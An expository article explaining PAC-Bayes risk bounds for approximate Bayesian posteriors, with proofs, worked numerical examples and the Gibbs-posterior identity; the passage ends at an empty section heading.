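# PAC-Bayes bounds as performance guarantees for approximate Bayesian inference

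## Approximate posteriors and the two kinds of guarantee

Bayesian inference uses data to produce a probability distribution over possible models instead of choosing one model. The statistician starts with a prior distribution, multiplies it by a measure of how well each model fits the data, and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one, which gives the posterior distribution. For most models used in practice, the exact rescaling takes too much computation, so people predict with an approximate posterior that is easier to compute.

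PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems from statistical learning theory that give an upper limit on the error a distribution over predictors will make on new data. The limit holds with high probability, even if the model is wrong. Because the bounds apply to any such distribution, they also cover approximate posteriors, which mostly come with no guarantee about how well they predict.

### A linear classifier with a Gaussian prior

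Suppose we want to predict whether a person has diabetes from a few measurements, such as age and blood glucose. The measurements form a vector x of d numbers, and the label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector θ, with one weight per measurement, and predicts +1 when the weighted sum θ·x is positive and −1 otherwise. Researchers have tested so many new algorithms on one small diabetes data set, with 532 people and eight weights, that Chopin and Ridgway (2015) titled a paper *Leave Pima Indians alone* to ask for a change.

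The Bayesian version turns the weighted sum into a probability. The model gives label y the probability F(y θ·x), where F is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. The logistic curve F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) gives logistic regression, and the cumulative curve of the normal distribution gives probit regression. The prior π is a Gaussian centred at zero, which gives very large weights little probability. Bayes' rule then yields

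p(θ | data) = π(θ) F(y₁ θ·x₁) ⋯ F(yₙ θ·xₙ) / Z,

where Z is the integral of the numerator over every possible θ.

The numerator is easy to compute, since any one θ takes n small multiplications, but Z is hard. Z would have a textbook formula if each factor F were Gaussian in θ, because the whole product would then be Gaussian. But F is S-shaped, so the Gaussian prior is not conjugate to the likelihood, and each new example adds a factor that cannot be combined with the others into a simpler form. Wang, Wang and Powell (2015), in *The Knowledge Gradient with Logistic Belief Models for Binary Classification*, call both the posterior and its normalising integral intractable. A grid with ten values per weight is feasible for the diabetes data, where it has 10⁸ points, but not for a credit-scoring data set with 25 weights, where it has 10²⁵. Without Z, one can still compute how much more probable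 one weight vector is than another, but averaging predictions over the posterior requires solving integrals of the same kind.

Calling a posterior "intractable" has more to do with how much computation it requires than with whether it has a known formula. *Scalable and Accurate Variational Bayes for High-Dimensional Binary Regression Models* (2019) recounts that the exact posterior for probit regression is a unified skew-normal distribution, but still uses approximations to scale up the computation.

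### Four ways to approximate the posterior

The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the log-density curves there, and returns the Gaussian with that centre and curvature. It doesn't need Z, because dividing by Z doesn't move the peak. It is fast but ignores the posterior's shape away from the peak.

Variational inference (VI) fixes a convenient family of distributions, often Gaussians, and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior in Kullback-Leibler divergence (defined below). Z contributes only a constant to this divergence, so the search can ignore it. The chosen q tends to be narrower than the posterior. In *A Geometric View of Posterior Approximation* (2015), for example, the variational Gaussian for a logistic regression with 100 examples was more compact than the true posterior.

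Expectation propagation (EP) replaces each non-Gaussian factor F with a Gaussian one. It cycles through the factors and adjusts each replacement until the overall approximation has the same mean and covariance as it would with the true factor in the replacement's place.

Monte Carlo methods approximate the posterior with random weight vectors, drawn either by a random walk through the space of weights (Markov chain Monte Carlo) or from a simpler distribution and then reweighted (importance sampling). With enough running time, their error can be made as small as the user likes, but the time needed can be prohibitive. In Chopin and Ridgway's tests, importance sampling was close to ideal on most of the small data sets and useless on three larger ones, where the models had 61 to 180 weights.

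Laplace, VI and EP have no such setting to adjust. Chopin and Ridgway describe them as fast methods with an approximation error "which is difficult to assess". Each returns a Gaussian with no indication of how good the approximation is.

### Loss, risk and divergence

A loss function measures how good a prediction is by assigning it a number, which is larger for worse predictions. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The log loss is −log of the probability that the predictor gave to the label that occurred, so it is large for confident mistakes.

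The risk R(θ) is the expected loss of predictor θ on a new example from the same source as the training data. The empirical risk r(θ) is its average loss on the n training examples. If a weight vector misclassifies 133 of the 532 people in the diabetes data, its empirical risk under 0-1 loss is 0.25. We can't compute R(θ) because we don't know the source. The empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of R(θ) if θ was fixed in advance, but it is usually too low if θ was chosen because it did well on the training data. Learning theory is largely about how far below R(θ) it can be.

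These definitions extend to a distribution q over weight vectors by averaging, so the risk of q is the average of R(θ) over θ drawn from q. This is the expected loss of a randomised predictor, which draws a fresh θ from q for every prediction. Bayesians normally use an averaged predictor instead, which averages the probabilities assigned to each label over θ drawn from q and predicts with the result. The two can perform differently, and the PAC-Bayes theorems apply most directly to the randomised one.

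The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(a‖b) is the average, under a, of log(a/b), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero only when a and b are the same, and infinite when a gives probability to something that b rules out. It is not symmetric. If a is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and b is a fair coin, KL(a‖b) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats, while KL(b‖a) ≈ 0.51 nats. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with unit variance in every direction is half the squared distance between their means.

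### Closeness to the posterior and quality of prediction

An approximate posterior q can come with a guarantee that it is close to the exact posterior or a guarantee that it has low risk. A medical statistician reporting how uncertain the effect of blood glucose is needs the first, because the exact posterior is what they want to report, while a clinic that wants few wrong diagnoses needs the second.

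Chopin and Ridgway measured how closely approximate posteriors match exact ones. For each weight, they computed the overlap between the approximate and exact distributions, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. Shifting a bell curve by a tenth of its standard deviation lowers the score by about 0.04. EP scored about 0.99 across their small data sets, and the Laplace method generally scored lower. These results are reassuring, but the exact distributions came from a very long Monte Carlo run, which fast methods are meant to avoid, so the check is impractical as a routine safeguard. The score also treats each weight separately, so it can miss errors in how the weights vary together.

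For a loss between 0 and 1, the risks of q and of the exact posterior differ by at most the square root of KL(q‖posterior)/2, so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a difference of at most 0.1. A q close to the exact posterior therefore predicts about as well as the exact posterior does, whether that is well or badly. If the labels came from the model, with θ drawn from the prior, no method could on average achieve a lower log loss than the exact posterior's averaged predictor. This argument doesn't apply when the model is wrong.

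An exact posterior can predict much worse than a poor approximation to it, as a contrived example shows. Suppose a logistic model has one input x and one weight θ, and every true label is +1. In 80 per cent of examples x = 1, and in the other 20 per cent a recording fault gives x = −10. Under 0-1 loss, any positive θ has a risk of 0.2, because it misclassifies only the faulty examples, and any negative θ has a risk of 0.8. But at θ = 1 the model gives the true label of each faulty example a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of all the examples together, so the faulty ones count heavily against positive weights. The expected log loss is smallest at θ ≈ −0.13, and the exact posterior concentrates there as data accumulate, so it ends up misclassifying 80 per cent of new examples. A narrow Gaussian around θ = 1 approximates that posterior very badly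 but misclassifies only 20 per cent.

Whether the posterior looks sensible depends on the loss. Under log loss it does again, since the loss per example is about 0.66 at θ = −0.13 and about 2.25 at θ = 1. As the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes, the Bayesian posterior is the same whatever loss the user cares about, so it cannot be the best choice for all of them. Even under log loss, it may not be the best choice. When the model is wrong, a spread of weight vectors may together predict better than any single one, but the posterior typically concentrates on a single one as the data grow.

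There is also some evidence from practice. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, points to experiments by Kearns and colleagues in 1995, in which Bayesian methods tended to overfit where their assumptions failed. Sheth and Khardon (2017), in *Excess Risk Bounds for the Bayes Risk using Variational Inference in Latent Gaussian Models*, noticed that standard VI minimises a training objective based on the randomised predictor, although users judge the result by the averaged one. They tried an algorithm that minimises the averaged predictor's training loss plus a KL penalty, and returns a distribution with no Bayesian interpretation. In their experiments on topic models of text, each algorithm did best on its own objective, so the non-Bayesian one did best on the averaged predictor's loss, although one of the variational methods came close. They also remark that much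 less was known about the loss of approximate posteriors, whether or not the model is correct, than about how to compute them.

So q's risk and its distance from the posterior need separate proofs. PAC-Bayes bounds address risk.

### Where PAC-Bayes came from

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term introduced by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives the example of a guarantee that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. The probability refers to the draw of the training set. Foong, Burt and Antorán (2021), in *An Introduction to PAC-Bayes*, warn Bayesian readers that this reverses their habits. A Bayesian treats the data as fixed once seen and puts probabilities on whatever is unknown. In the PAC setting, the source of the data is unknown but fixed, and the data set is treated as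 random even after the analyst has seen it. The guarantee therefore covers every possible source. The analyst has to assume only that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as future ones, and has to accept a small chance of an unrepresentative sample. If next year's patients differ from this year's, the guarantee no longer applies.

In the 1990s, some Bayesian algorithms worked well, but the existing PAC theorems did not cover them. David MacKay had conjectured a link between Z, which Bayesians call the evidence, and performance on new data. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) established the first formal link. According to *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Shawe-Taylor, 2010), its guarantee improved with the volume of a sphere that fits inside the region of weight vectors that make no training errors. The bound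 also depended on the number of dimensions.

A year later McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved guarantees for an arbitrary prior on an arbitrary set of predictors. He wanted to combine a Bayesian prior, which lets people put in what they know about a problem, with a PAC theorem, which remains valid if what they know is mistaken. In his 2003 paper McAllester describes the result as a guarantee "independent of any truth of the prior". The name "PAC-Bayesian" comes from a resemblance he noticed between the reference distribution in his theorems and a Bayesian prior, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024).

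The terms "prior" and "posterior" are broader in PAC-Bayes than in Bayesian inference. A PAC-Bayes prior π is any distribution over predictors fixed before seeing the training data. It need not express a belief, and according to *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) it "acts as an analytical device" that the learning algorithm may or may not use. A badly chosen π loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. A Bayesian posterior is uniquely determined by the prior, the model and the data, whereas a PAC-Bayes posterior is any distribution q chosen after seeing the data. A Gaussian from the Laplace method or from EP therefore qualifies without modification, as does the narrow Gaussian around θ = 1 that was so far from the exact answer.

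## What a PAC-Bayes bound says and how it is proved

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the risk of a distribution q over predictors using two computable quantities, its loss on the training data and its divergence from the prior π. Here r(q) is the empirical risk of q and R(q) is its risk, both averaged over θ drawn from q.

The bounds in this section hold if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the n training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future examples, and the analyst fixes π before seeing the data. The analyst also chooses δ, the acceptable probability that a bound fails, such as 0.05.

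### Three forms of the bound

The linear form is the easiest to prove, and Alquier credits it to the statistician Olivier Catoni. The analyst picks a number λ > 0 before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all q at once,

R(q) ≤ r(q) + (KL(q‖π) + log(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

A large λ reduces the weight on the KL divergence but increases the last term, and a small λ does the opposite. The bound is smallest at λ = √(8n(KL(q‖π) + log(1/δ))), where the last two terms sum to √((KL(q‖π) + log(1/δ))/(2n)). But this value depends on q, and therefore on the data, so the analyst can't use it. The usual remedy is to choose K candidate values in advance and use the one that gives the smallest bound. This replaces log(1/δ) with log(K/δ), a small increase.

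The square-root form has no λ:

R(q) ≤ r(q) + √((KL(q‖π) + log(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

McAllester proved the original version, with larger constants. Alquier (2025), in *PAC-Bayes bounds*, shows that the square root equals the smallest value, over all λ, of the last two terms of the linear form with log(1/δ) replaced by log(2√n/δ). The analyst can therefore choose λ after seeing the data if log(2√n), which is 5.3 nats when n = 10,000, is added to log(1/δ).

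The binary-kl form measures the gap between r(q) and R(q) as if they were the biases of two coins. For numbers a and b between 0 and 1, let

kl(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b. Then

kl(r(q)‖R(q)) ≤ (KL(q‖π) + log(2√n/δ))/n.

The upper bound on the risk is the largest p for which kl(r(q)‖p) does not exceed the right-hand side. This p has no closed-form expression, but a computer can find it numerically in a fraction of a second.

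According to *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Langford and Seeger proved this bound for the 0-1 loss, and Maurer extended it to any loss between 0 and 1. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2013), Maurer also reduced the logarithmic term from log(2n) to log(2√n). He calls the improvement "not spectacular", but it looks better in terms of the failure probability δ. With n = 10,000, if the older version gives a limit with a failure probability of 1 in 100, his version gives the same limit with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000.

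The square-root form follows from the binary-kl form through Pinsker's inequality, kl(a‖b) ≥ 2(a − b)², so the binary-kl form is never looser. Whatever the error rate, the square-root form allows for a variance of 0.25, which is the variance of the 0-1 loss when a predictor errs half the time. When a predictor errs 5 per cent of the time, the variance is only 0.0475, so its training error is a more precise estimate of its risk. The binary-kl form accounts for this, and its advantage is largest when the training error is close to zero.

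### With probability 1 − δ, for all q at once

The failure probability δ covers all q at once. Suppose 100 research groups each collect their own 10,000 examples from the same source, with δ = 0.05. On average, at most five of them will get a sample on which the inequality fails for some q. For the other groups it holds for every q, including any chosen later, but no group can tell which kind of sample it has.

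A weaker guarantee would hold with probability 1 − δ for each q separately. The samples on which it fails could then differ from one q to another, so the guarantee could fail nearly every time for an analyst who chooses q after seeing the data. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips, any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62 per cent. Picking the best guesser afterwards and quoting the 1 in 1,024 chance is the same mistake as applying a guarantee for one fixed predictor to the predictor that did best in training.

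Raising the confidence level loosens the bounds only slightly, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 3.9 nats to the numerator of each of the three bounds.

### A proof in four steps

The proof of the linear form takes four steps. It shows that the gap between risk and training error is rarely large for a typical predictor under π, then bounds how much larger the gap can be under q.

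**Hoeffding's lemma for one θ.** For a predictor θ chosen without looking at the data, the gap R(θ) − r(θ) varies from one training set to another. The proof uses the average of exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) over training sets. Because the exponential gives large gaps heavy weight, a small average means large gaps are rare.

If ℓᵢ is the loss of θ on example i, this exponential is a product of n factors, exp((λ/n)(R(θ) − ℓᵢ)). The examples are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. They come from the same source as future examples, so each ℓᵢ averages to R(θ) and the exponent in each factor averages to zero. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma applies: if a variable U has mean zero and takes values in an interval of length 1, then exp(tU) has an average of at most exp(t²/8). (A Gaussian with variance 1/4 attains this value exactly, and 1/4 is the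 largest variance such a U can have.) With t = λ/n, multiplying the n factors together gives

average over training sets of exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

**Averaging over the prior.** The inequality holds for every θ, so it also holds on average over θ drawn from π. The order of the two averages doesn't matter, because π is the same for every training set. So one can average over π first. For a given training set, let

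A = average under π of exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))).

A depends on the training set but not on q, and its average over training sets is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). Bounding this average is the only step that uses the assumption that the analyst fixed π in advance. Nobody can compute A, since R(θ) is unknown, but the proof needs only that A is usually small.

**Change of measure.** The next step moves from π to q. It uses an inequality that the literature names after the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan. For any function h of θ and any distribution q,

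average of h under q ≤ KL(q‖π) + log(average of exp(h) under π).

This is easy to check when π is uniform over 100 predictors and q puts all its probability on one of them, θ*. Then KL(q‖π) = log 100, and the right-hand side is the logarithm of the sum of exp(h) over all 100 predictors. The sum includes exp(h(θ*)), so its logarithm is at least h(θ*).

In the general proof, subtracting KL(q‖π) from the average of h under q gives the average under q of log(exp(h)·π/q). The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so this is at most the logarithm of the average under q of exp(h)·π/q. The factor π/q turns the average under q into an average under π, which leaves log(average of exp(h) under π).

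Now take h(θ) = λ(R(θ) − r(θ)). The inequality becomes

λ(R(q) − r(q)) ≤ KL(q‖π) + log A.

This statement holds deterministically, for every training set and every q. This step is also why the bound uses KL(q‖π), and other change-of-measure inequalities lead to other divergences.

**Markov's inequality.** A non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Applied to A, this means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

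A ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))/δ, and therefore log A ≤ λ²/(8n) + log(1/δ).

Substituting this into the previous inequality and dividing by λ gives the linear form. ∎

The binary-kl form has almost the same proof, with h(θ) = n·kl(r(θ)‖R(θ)). Maurer showed that the average of exp(h(θ)) over training sets is at most 2√n for any fixed θ, which gives the log(2√n) term. The last step uses the convexity of kl, which implies that kl(r(q)‖R(q)) is no larger than the average of kl(r(θ)‖R(θ)) under q. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step. He also proved that for the 0-1 loss the average of exp(h(θ)) is at least √n, so removing the √n requires a different kind of proof.

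### What happens when an assumption fails

The three assumptions have different jobs in the proof, and it helps to see what goes wrong without each of them.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent. If the 10,000 examples come from 1,000 patients with ten identical records each, the average loss fluctuates as if n were 1,000. Hoeffding's lemma then gives exp(λ²/(8 × 1,000)), so a bound computed with n = 10,000 is too low.

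If the loss is unbounded, a training set can easily miss a rare but enormous loss. A loss of one million that occurs once in a million examples adds 1 to the risk, but 99 per cent of training sets with 10,000 examples don't contain it. The log loss is unbounded, so the three bounds do not cover it as stated.

The most serious error is to choose the prior after seeing the data. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, and the learning algorithm memorizes the 10,000 training labels and guesses at random on everything else. Its training error is 0 and its risk is 0.5. If an analyst sets π equal to q after seeing the data, KL(q‖π) = 0, and the binary-kl form then gives a false upper bound of 0.0008 on the risk.

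A prior chosen without seeing the training data gives a correct bound in this example. Suppose the set of possible inputs is so large that the 10,000 training inputs are all different, and let π label each possible input by a coin flip. The memorising algorithm fixes the labels of the 10,000 inputs it has seen and keeps the coin flips for the rest, so KL(q‖π) = 10,000 × log 2 ≈ 6,931 nats. The binary-kl form then bounds the risk by 0.5004, which is almost exactly the true risk.

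Researchers have loosened all three assumptions. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* points out that the assumptions are needed only to limit the average of A over training sets, because the change-of-measure step and Markov's inequality work without them. Any other way of limiting that average also gives a valid bound. The paper limits it for a prior that depends on the training data through a Gibbs distribution, and for the square loss, which has no upper limit. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (2026) derives PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent data, but still assumes a loss between 0 and 1 and a prior independent of the observations.

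### Choosing q after seeing the data

The only random event in the proof concerns A, which does not involve q. If A is small for the training set, the inequality holds for every q, so the analyst can try a thousand candidates and keep the one with the smallest bound without correcting for the search. The only penalty is KL(q‖π), which depends on the chosen q and not on how many others the analyst tried.

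The union bound is the older way to account for choosing a predictor after seeing the data. It adds up the failure probabilities of all the predictors that might be chosen. With 100 predictors, each gets a failure probability of δ/100, so log(1/δ) in the bound becomes log(100/δ). Alquier gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the lowest error on those examples is 0.26. With δ = 0.05, the bound on that classifier's risk is about 0.322. PAC-Bayes gives the same result when π is uniform over the 100 classifiers and q picks one of them, because KL(q‖π) is then log 100.

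But the union bound stops working when there are infinitely many predictors, as with a weight vector, because the failure probabilities no longer have a finite sum. The KL divergence avoids this problem. It can also be smaller in the finite case. If ten of the 100 classifiers do equally well on the training data, spreading q evenly over those ten gives a KL divergence of log 10 instead of log 100, with the same training error. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* compares older bounds, which depend on the richness of the whole set of predictors, to a buffet where guests pay at the entrance, and PAC-Bayes to one where they pay at the exit for what they took.

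The proof also doesn't depend on how the analyst obtained q, and it uses neither a likelihood nor Bayes' rule. The linear bound is smallest when q is the Gibbs posterior, but it holds for any q. Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) already notes that one may prefer a q from another class for computational reasons. To bound the risk of such a q, the analyst needs only r(q) and KL(q‖π), and the latter has a simple formula if q and π are both Gaussian.

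The bound gives no guarantee when KL(q‖π) is infinite. This happens, for example, when π is a Gaussian and q puts all its probability on a single weight vector, since a Gaussian gives any single point probability zero. So a method that returns one best θ has no PAC-Bayes guarantee under a continuous prior unless we add noise to θ.

### A worked example

Suppose n = 10,000, the average training error under q is 0.05, KL(q‖π) = 50 nats, and δ = 0.05.

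Suppose the prior π is uniform over a region of weight vectors and q is uniform over a smaller region inside it. KL(q‖π) is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two volumes, so a KL of 50 nats means that q's region is smaller by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. With 25 weights, this amounts to narrowing the range of each weight by a factor of 7.4. If π and q are Gaussian instead, 25 weights give roughly 50 nats when each has, under q, a tenth of the prior's standard deviation and a mean 0.6 prior standard deviations from zero.

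In the square-root form, log(2√n/δ) = log 4,000 ≈ 8.3, so the numerator is 58.3. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.0029, and its square root is 0.054. The risk is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.054 = 0.104.

For the binary-kl form, the right-hand side is 58.3/10,000 = 0.00583. At p = 0.07, kl(0.05‖p) ≈ 0.0034, which is too small, and at p = 0.08 it is about 0.0070, which is too large. The two sides are equal at p ≈ 0.077.

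| Form of the bound | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 2,000 | 0.101 |
| Linear, λ = 10,000 | 0.180 |
| Linear, best of ten values of λ (1, e, e², …, e⁹) | 0.106 |
| Square-root | 0.104 |
| Binary-kl | 0.077 |

The linear form does slightly better than the square-root form at λ = 2,000, but an analyst would benefit only by choosing a value near that in advance. At λ = 10,000 it is much worse. Using the list of ten candidates removes most of the risk of a bad guess. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) describes Maurer's bound as behaving like a linear bound that holds for all values of the parameter at once, with a small added logarithmic term.

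Most of what remains comes from the 50 nats. For a single predictor fixed in advance, with a training error of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the risk to 0.062. The confidence level matters little by comparison, since lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the binary-kl limit only from 0.077 to 0.078.

The choice of form matters more as the training error falls. With a training error of zero and everything else unchanged, the square-root form gives a bound of 0.054, while the binary-kl form gives 0.0058, about one ninth as large.

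### Average risk and lower limits

All three bounds limit R(q), the average risk of the randomised predictor, so a single θ drawn from q can have a higher risk than the bound. If the average is at most 0.077, at most half of the draws can have a risk above 0.154. Alquier gives a separate theorem for a single draw, which replaces the KL divergence with log(q(θ)/π(θ)) at the drawn θ. The probability in that theorem is over both the training set and the draw. Whether a bound on R(q) also holds for the averaged predictor depends on the loss.

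The linear and square-root forms also give no lower limit on the risk, so a certificate of 0.104 is compatible with a true risk of 0.05 or less. Alquier shows that swapping R(q) and r(q) in the linear form gives another valid bound, with the same proof, which limits the risk from below. The binary-kl form already covers both directions, because a risk far below the training error also makes kl(r(q)‖R(q)) large. In the worked example, the smallest p with kl(0.05‖p) ≤ 0.00583 is about 0.030, so on the same event of probability 0.95, the risk is between 0.030 and 0.077.

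A poor certificate is therefore not evidence of poor predictions. If KL(q‖π) were 20,000 instead of 50, the square-root form would bound the risk by a number above 1, which holds for any predictor, and the binary-kl form would place the risk between almost 0 and 0.90. The actual risk of q could still be 0.05.

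## What a PAC-Bayes bound charges for approximation

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every distribution q, but its value depends on q. In the linear form, one distribution minimizes the bound, and we can write down its formula. For any other q, the bound is larger by an amount proportional to the KL divergence of q from that minimizer. This divergence therefore determines exactly how much an approximation raises the guaranteed risk.

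### The distribution with the smallest bound

Fix λ before seeing the data, as the linear form requires. Only two terms in the bound then depend on q, so the smallest bound belongs to the q that minimises

J(q) = r(q) + KL(q‖π)/λ.

The training error r(q) is smallest when q concentrates on the weight vectors that fit best, and the KL divergence is smallest when q equals the prior. λ sets their relative weight in the bound. With λ = 1,000, one more nat of KL divergence raises the bound as much as one extra error per 1,000 training examples.

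The minimiser is the Gibbs posterior

G(θ) = π(θ) exp(−λ r(θ)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(−λ r(θ)) under π.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule. With the log loss and λ = n, exp(−λ r(θ)) is the likelihood and G is the exact Bayesian posterior. With other losses, G needs no likelihood. Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, mention that econometricians and Bayesian decision theorists arrived at the same distribution for their own reasons. The name "Gibbs posterior" comes from thermodynamics, where r would be an energy and λ an inverse temperature.

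Suppose 100 classifiers have equal prior probability, and one has a training error of 0.05 while the other 99 have a training error of 0.06. The classifier with the lowest training error gets 2.7 per cent of the probability under G at λ = 100 and 99.6 per cent at λ = 1,000.

### An identity for every other distribution

To see why G is the minimiser, take any q and compare it with G. The definition of G gives

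log(q(θ)/G(θ)) = log(q(θ)/π(θ)) + λ r(θ) + log Z.

Averaging both sides over θ drawn from q turns the two log ratios into KL divergences:

KL(q‖G) = KL(q‖π) + λ r(q) + log Z.

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives

r(q) + KL(q‖π)/λ = −(1/λ) log Z + KL(q‖G)/λ.

Alquier and colleagues use this identity throughout their proofs. It follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every training set and every q with finite KL(q‖π). The left-hand side is J(q). On the right, −(1/λ) log Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖G) is zero when q = G and positive otherwise. So G is the only minimiser of J, and the minimum is −(1/λ) log Z.

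The identity also shows how loose the change-of-measure step in the bound's proof is. Alquier proves that step by showing that the two sides of the inequality differ by a KL divergence, which is zero for exactly one distribution.

Variational inference picks the member of the family with the smallest KL(q‖G), which by the identity also has the smallest J and hence the smallest linear bound. *PAC-Bayes Meets Variational Inference* (Chérief-Abdellatif, 2025) describes two perspectives on this method. One can in principle compute the posterior and then project it onto the family ("update-then-project"), or restrict the family and then minimise the bound ("constrain-then-optimize"). Alquier points out that the two procedures generally give different answers with a divergence other than KL.

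### What 20 nats cost

Putting the identity into the linear form gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all q at once,

R(q) ≤ [−(1/λ) log Z + log(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8n)] + KL(q‖G)/λ.

The bracket is the bound for the Gibbs posterior G. For any approximate posterior q, whatever algorithm produced it, the bound is therefore larger by KL(q‖G)/λ. With λ = 1,000, an approximation with KL(q‖G) = 20 nats has a bound 0.02 higher than G's.

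The q from the worked example in the previous section has a training error of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 50 nats from the prior. Suppose the Gibbs posterior has a training error of 0.045 and a KL divergence of 35 nats. With λ = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

| | Training error | KL from the prior | J | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs posterior | 0.045 | 35 nats | 0.080 | 0.096 |
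| Approximation q | 0.050 | 50 nats | 0.100 | 0.116 |

By the identity, KL(q‖G) = 1,000 × (0.100 − 0.080) = 20 nats. The bound of 0.116, computed from r(q) and KL(q‖π), already includes the penalty for approximation, so an analyst should not add it again.

A statistician who wanted the posterior itself would consider 20 nats a very poor match. If G is a Gaussian over 25 weights and q has the same covariance but a different mean, 20 nats corresponds to an error of about 1.3 standard deviations in every weight. Each weight would then score about 0.53 on the overlap measure that Chopin and Ridgway used, compared with the 0.99 they found for EP.

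Errors in the width of q raise the bound by unequal amounts. In the table, G is again a Gaussian over 25 weights, and q has the same mean as G.

| Standard deviation of q, relative to G | KL(q‖G) | Charge at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 nats | 0.008 |
| Double | 20 nats | 0.020 |
| Triple | 73 nats | 0.073 |

The charge uses the reverse KL, which is large when q gives probability to weight vectors that are unlikely under G and small when q leaves out weight vectors that are likely under G. If G has two equally large, well-separated peaks and q reproduces only one of them, KL(q‖G) is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the charge is 0.0007. q misses half of the posterior, but the weight vectors it keeps predict the training data as well as those it leaves out.

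The inequality from the first section limits the difference between the risks of q and the exact posterior to √(KL/2). At 20 nats this limit is above 3, so it gives no information. The charge is much smaller because it is the difference between two guarantees. The actual risks of q and G can differ by more than 0.02, in either direction, as long as each stays below its own bound. On the diabetes data, Alquier and colleagues found that a variational Gaussian misclassified 21.3 per cent of cases, while a Monte Carlo approximation to the Gibbs posterior misclassified 22.3 per cent. They suggest that the variational approximation may do better in such cases because it concentrates more around the peak.

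A larger λ reduces the amount that each nat of KL(q‖G) adds to the bound, but it also changes G. When the training error is roughly quadratic around its minimum and the prior is nearly flat there, raising λ from 1,000 to 4,000 halves the width of G. A q that matched the old G exactly is then twice as wide as the new one. With 25 weights, KL(q‖G) is about 20 nats, which adds 0.005 to the bound.

The square-root form equals the smallest linear bound over all λ, with a slightly larger logarithmic term. Its minimiser is therefore also a Gibbs posterior G, at the λ that gives the smallest bound. At that λ, the square-root bound for an approximation q exceeds the bound for G by at most KL(q‖G)/λ.

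### From the training error to the best achievable risk

The bounds so far contain Z or r(q), which depend on the training set, so we can't use them before the data arrive to judge whether q will predict well. An oracle bound makes this possible by comparing the risk of q with the best achievable risk.

Alquier and colleagues state oracle bounds for the Gibbs posterior and for variational inference. The version for an arbitrary q follows from their Theorem 4.1, which is a more general version of the linear form, and the identity. The proof also uses the linear form with R and r swapped. Giving each inequality a failure probability of δ/2, we have, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all distributions q and ρ at once,

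R(q) ≤ J(q) + log(2/δ)/λ + λ/(8n),

r(ρ) ≤ R(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ + log(2/δ)/λ + λ/(8n).

The identity says that J(q) = J(G) + KL(q‖G)/λ. Since G minimises J, J(G) is at most J(ρ) = r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ, whatever ρ is. Replacing r(ρ) by its upper limit gives

R(q) ≤ R(ρ) + 2(KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/δ))/λ + λ/(4n) + KL(q‖G)/λ.

Here ρ is a distribution used only in the proof. No algorithm has to find it, and it may depend on the unknown data distribution, so we can choose the ρ that minimizes the right-hand side. The approximation term is the same as before. The other terms have doubled because the proof bounds risk by training error and then training error by risk. Alquier shows that the doubling disappears for the Gibbs posterior if the bound only has to hold on average over training sets.

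Chérief-Abdellatif chooses ρ by restricting the prior to predictors whose risk is within a small margin of the best. KL(ρ‖π) is then minus the logarithm of the prior probability of that region. Suppose the prior gives a probability of one in a million to weight vectors whose risk is within 0.01 of the best, so that KL(ρ‖π) = 13.8 nats. With n = 10,000, λ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the Gibbs posterior's risk exceeds the best achievable risk by at most

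0.01 + 0.035 + 0.025 = 0.070.

For an approximation 20 nats away from the Gibbs posterior G, the limit is 0.090. With a million examples and λ = 10,000, the limits fall to 0.016 for G and 0.018 for an approximation 20 nats away from it.

### Certificates and oracle bounds

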